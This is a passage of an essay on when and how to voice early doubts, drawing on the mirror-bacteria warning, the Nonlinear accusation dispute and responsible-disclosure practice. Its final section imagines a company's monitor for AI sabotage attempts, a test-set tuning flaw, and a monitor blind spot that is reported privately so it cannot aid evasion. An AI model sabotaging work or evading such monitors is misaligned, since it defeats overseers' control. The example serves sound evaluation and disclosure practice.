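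Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to one made of mirror images. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread through soil and sea and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale.

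Some of the scientists who publicly warned against making such cells had once hoped to make them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had been working towards one but gave up the project. Before going public, she and others spent months examining the danger with specialists in fields such as immunology and ecology. Many were sceptical at first but changed their minds as they worked through the evidence.

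On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published their warning in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, to continue. The technical report covered how someone might build a mirror bacterium as well as the harm it could do. The group thought that anyone trying to build one would need at least another decade and a lot of money, which limited what an attacker could do with the report. Other scientists also needed enough detail to check it.

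In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror life. Some researchers thought the alarm was premature. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror-image molecules, argued that a mirror bacterium was still far off and that fear of it shouldn't hold back useful research. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that countries still hadn't agreed on a plan for dealing with the risk.

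This is an encouraging case for waiting, but the scientists had unusual advantages. They had years to spare, and few people could have acted on the idea or spoiled the plan by announcing it early. A group that discovers a fault in an AI system already on sale may have only days. The scientists also relied on blurting among themselves, because somebody had to tell people excited about a project that it might be catastrophic, before anyone had 300 pages of analysis to prove it.

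### Accusations against named people

Mistakenly doubting an argument does the doubter little harm, but a mistaken accusation can ruin someone's reputation. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Ben Pace accused the founders of Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, of treating two former employees badly. Two of the founders had earlier asked to visit an office Pace managed in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. He heard then that former employees felt taken advantage of but were afraid to come forward. He let the founders visit, because anyone could abuse a system that banned people on vague, anonymous reports.

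Someone at the office then gave him a more serious warning, and he spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. He interviewed 10 to 15 people and talked to the founders for three hours. He concluded that the employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had had "quite horrendous" experiences, and that their fear of retaliation was justified. At the top of the post he warned that he had mostly looked for negative information. He suggested that readers consider how bad they would expect the worst credible findings to be, then judge whether his were better or worse.

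The founders saw a draft less than a day before Pace published it, and it included accusations that were new to them. They asked for a week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for libel if he published without waiting. Someone else who read the draft that day told Pace it contained many errors, but he published on schedule.

Within days, Nonlinear posted screenshots that it said disproved the claim that nobody in the house would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill with covid. It said it disputed 85 claims in all. Its full reply, published in December, described Pace's post as well-intentioned but mostly based on complaints from two of Nonlinear's 21 employees, and attacked the credibility of one of the two. The two sides still disagreed about much of what had happened.

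Defenders of Pace's refusal to wait another week pointed out that five to ten sources and witnesses had prepared for a particular date, some because they expected retaliation, and that the founders had already discussed many of the concerns with him. One colleague feared that the requests for more time might never end, but later thought it plausible that they should have waited the extra week. A critic replied that Nonlinear couldn't have delayed the post indefinitely, since Pace alone decided when to publish. Another critic asked effective altruists to imagine a newspaper collecting only bad news about them for six months and then giving them a few days to answer.

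I think the critics have the better case on the extra week. Pace had first questioned one of the founders six months earlier, so another week would have lengthened the process by about 4 per cent. A week wouldn't have settled the dispute, because Nonlinear's full reply took more than three months, but Pace could have checked the screenshots before thousands of people read the claim. He could also have announced a final date in advance to address the fear of endless delay. The strongest argument against waiting is the danger to the sources, and outsiders can't easily judge how great it was.

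None of this is a reason to wait before asking a question. Pace's original doubt was that something might be wrong with how an organisation treated its staff. That was worth raising with the founders at once, and he did so over lunch on the second day of their visit.

### Making early doubts cheaper

The simplest practice is to say how sure you are and how much work you have done. A reader can then skip a ten-minute guess or give it little weight. Numbers make your confidence clearer than words alone. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries interpreted the UN climate panel's terms, such as "very likely", closer to the way the panel intended when the numerical range appeared beside them. Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels make people post more doubts. A label also can't do much to protect someone who is accused of something, since readers may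 remember the accusation and forget the label.

The Effective Altruism Forum has tried to make posting unfinished work more acceptable. At its draft amnesty events, which began in 2022, users post drafts they might otherwise never finish, with a note on what to expect. A writer risks less embarrassment if everyone else's post is rough too. The events do lead people to post, but we can't tell from the number of posts how many would have appeared anyway, or how many changed anyone's mind.

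In a meeting, members can make estimates, talk, and then estimate again. They can also share facts before preferences, since laboratory groups made better choices when members held their preferences back.

Letting junior members speak first means they don't have to contradict their boss, but the models of reputation gave only mixed support for this order. With a simultaneous vote, nobody has to go first. Expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration voted aloud in turn until 2007, when the agency switched to simultaneous voting. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the panels' votes and estimated that many members had been willing to follow earlier voters under the old system.

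Anonymity removes the fear of punishment. In a 1990 experiment by Terry Connolly, Leonard Jessup and Joseph Valacich, small groups typed ideas into computers, either under their names or anonymously, while a planted member criticized or supported them. The anonymous groups with a critic produced the most comments and the most original solutions. Named groups with a supporter produced the fewest, although they were the most satisfied. The average quality of ideas did not differ between conditions, so readers would still have had to pick out the good ones.

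Anonymous reports are hard to check, as Pace found. American aviation deals with this by using an intermediary. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA's staff can call a pilot back with questions before they remove the name and share the report. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, which suggests that many of them trust the system, though nobody can say exactly how many accidents it has prevented. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a team that hears complaints about people and organisations in the movement. In a comment on *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, a member of the team acknowledged that its role wasn't always clear. People are less likely to use a channel if they don't know what will happen to their report.

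Accusations call for a short delay with a fixed end. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and set a publication date, commonly 90 days later. This gives the manufacturer time to respond but doesn't let it postpone publication forever. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that manufacturers became about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. That supports setting a deadline for accusations too. People accused of misconduct need time to find evidence, but 90 days would usually leave others at risk for too long.

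### One doubt, from a private note to a public post

Suppose an AI company announces that its monitoring system caught 190 of 200 attempts by an AI to sabotage the company's work, or 95 per cent. A researcher at a nonprofit wonders whether the company used the same attempts to adjust the monitor. If it did, the result could overstate how well the monitor catches new attempts. She writes a dated note: "Was it tuned on the test cases? I think there's a 35% chance that it catches nine in ten new attempts."

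That afternoon she explains the problem to two colleagues and asks them to write down their own figures before she reveals hers. They write 50 and 70. The first has noticed a footnote that mentions adjustments "during testing", which supports her doubt. The second has found a kind of sabotage that the monitor seems to miss every time. Publishing this finding could help someone evade the monitor, so they report it privately to the company's security staff.

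She can still ask her question publicly. The same day, she posts on the Forum: "Did you adjust the monitor using any of these 200 attempts? If so, how did it do on the rest?" She adds that she has spent an hour on this and may have missed the answer. The question isn't an accusation, so she has no reason to give the company a week's notice.

Four days later an engineer replies that they had used 100 of the attempts to adjust the monitor. It caught 99 of those and 91 of the other 100. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50, so the 95 per cent figure was probably too high. But 91 per cent is still better than she had expected, and she raises her estimate from 35 to 55.

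One of her colleagues suspects that the company hid the split on purpose. She has no evidence of that, so she leaves it out. If she found an email suggesting it, she would send the company the exact accusation and her planned publication date, perhaps a week away, and would check any evidence it sent back.

Her final post is for journalists and officials as well as colleagues, so she says in plain language that the monitor missed about 1 in 11 new attempts, not 1 in 20. She adds that the test used only 100 new attempts, that the company had answered her question openly, and that her first guess had been too pessimistic.
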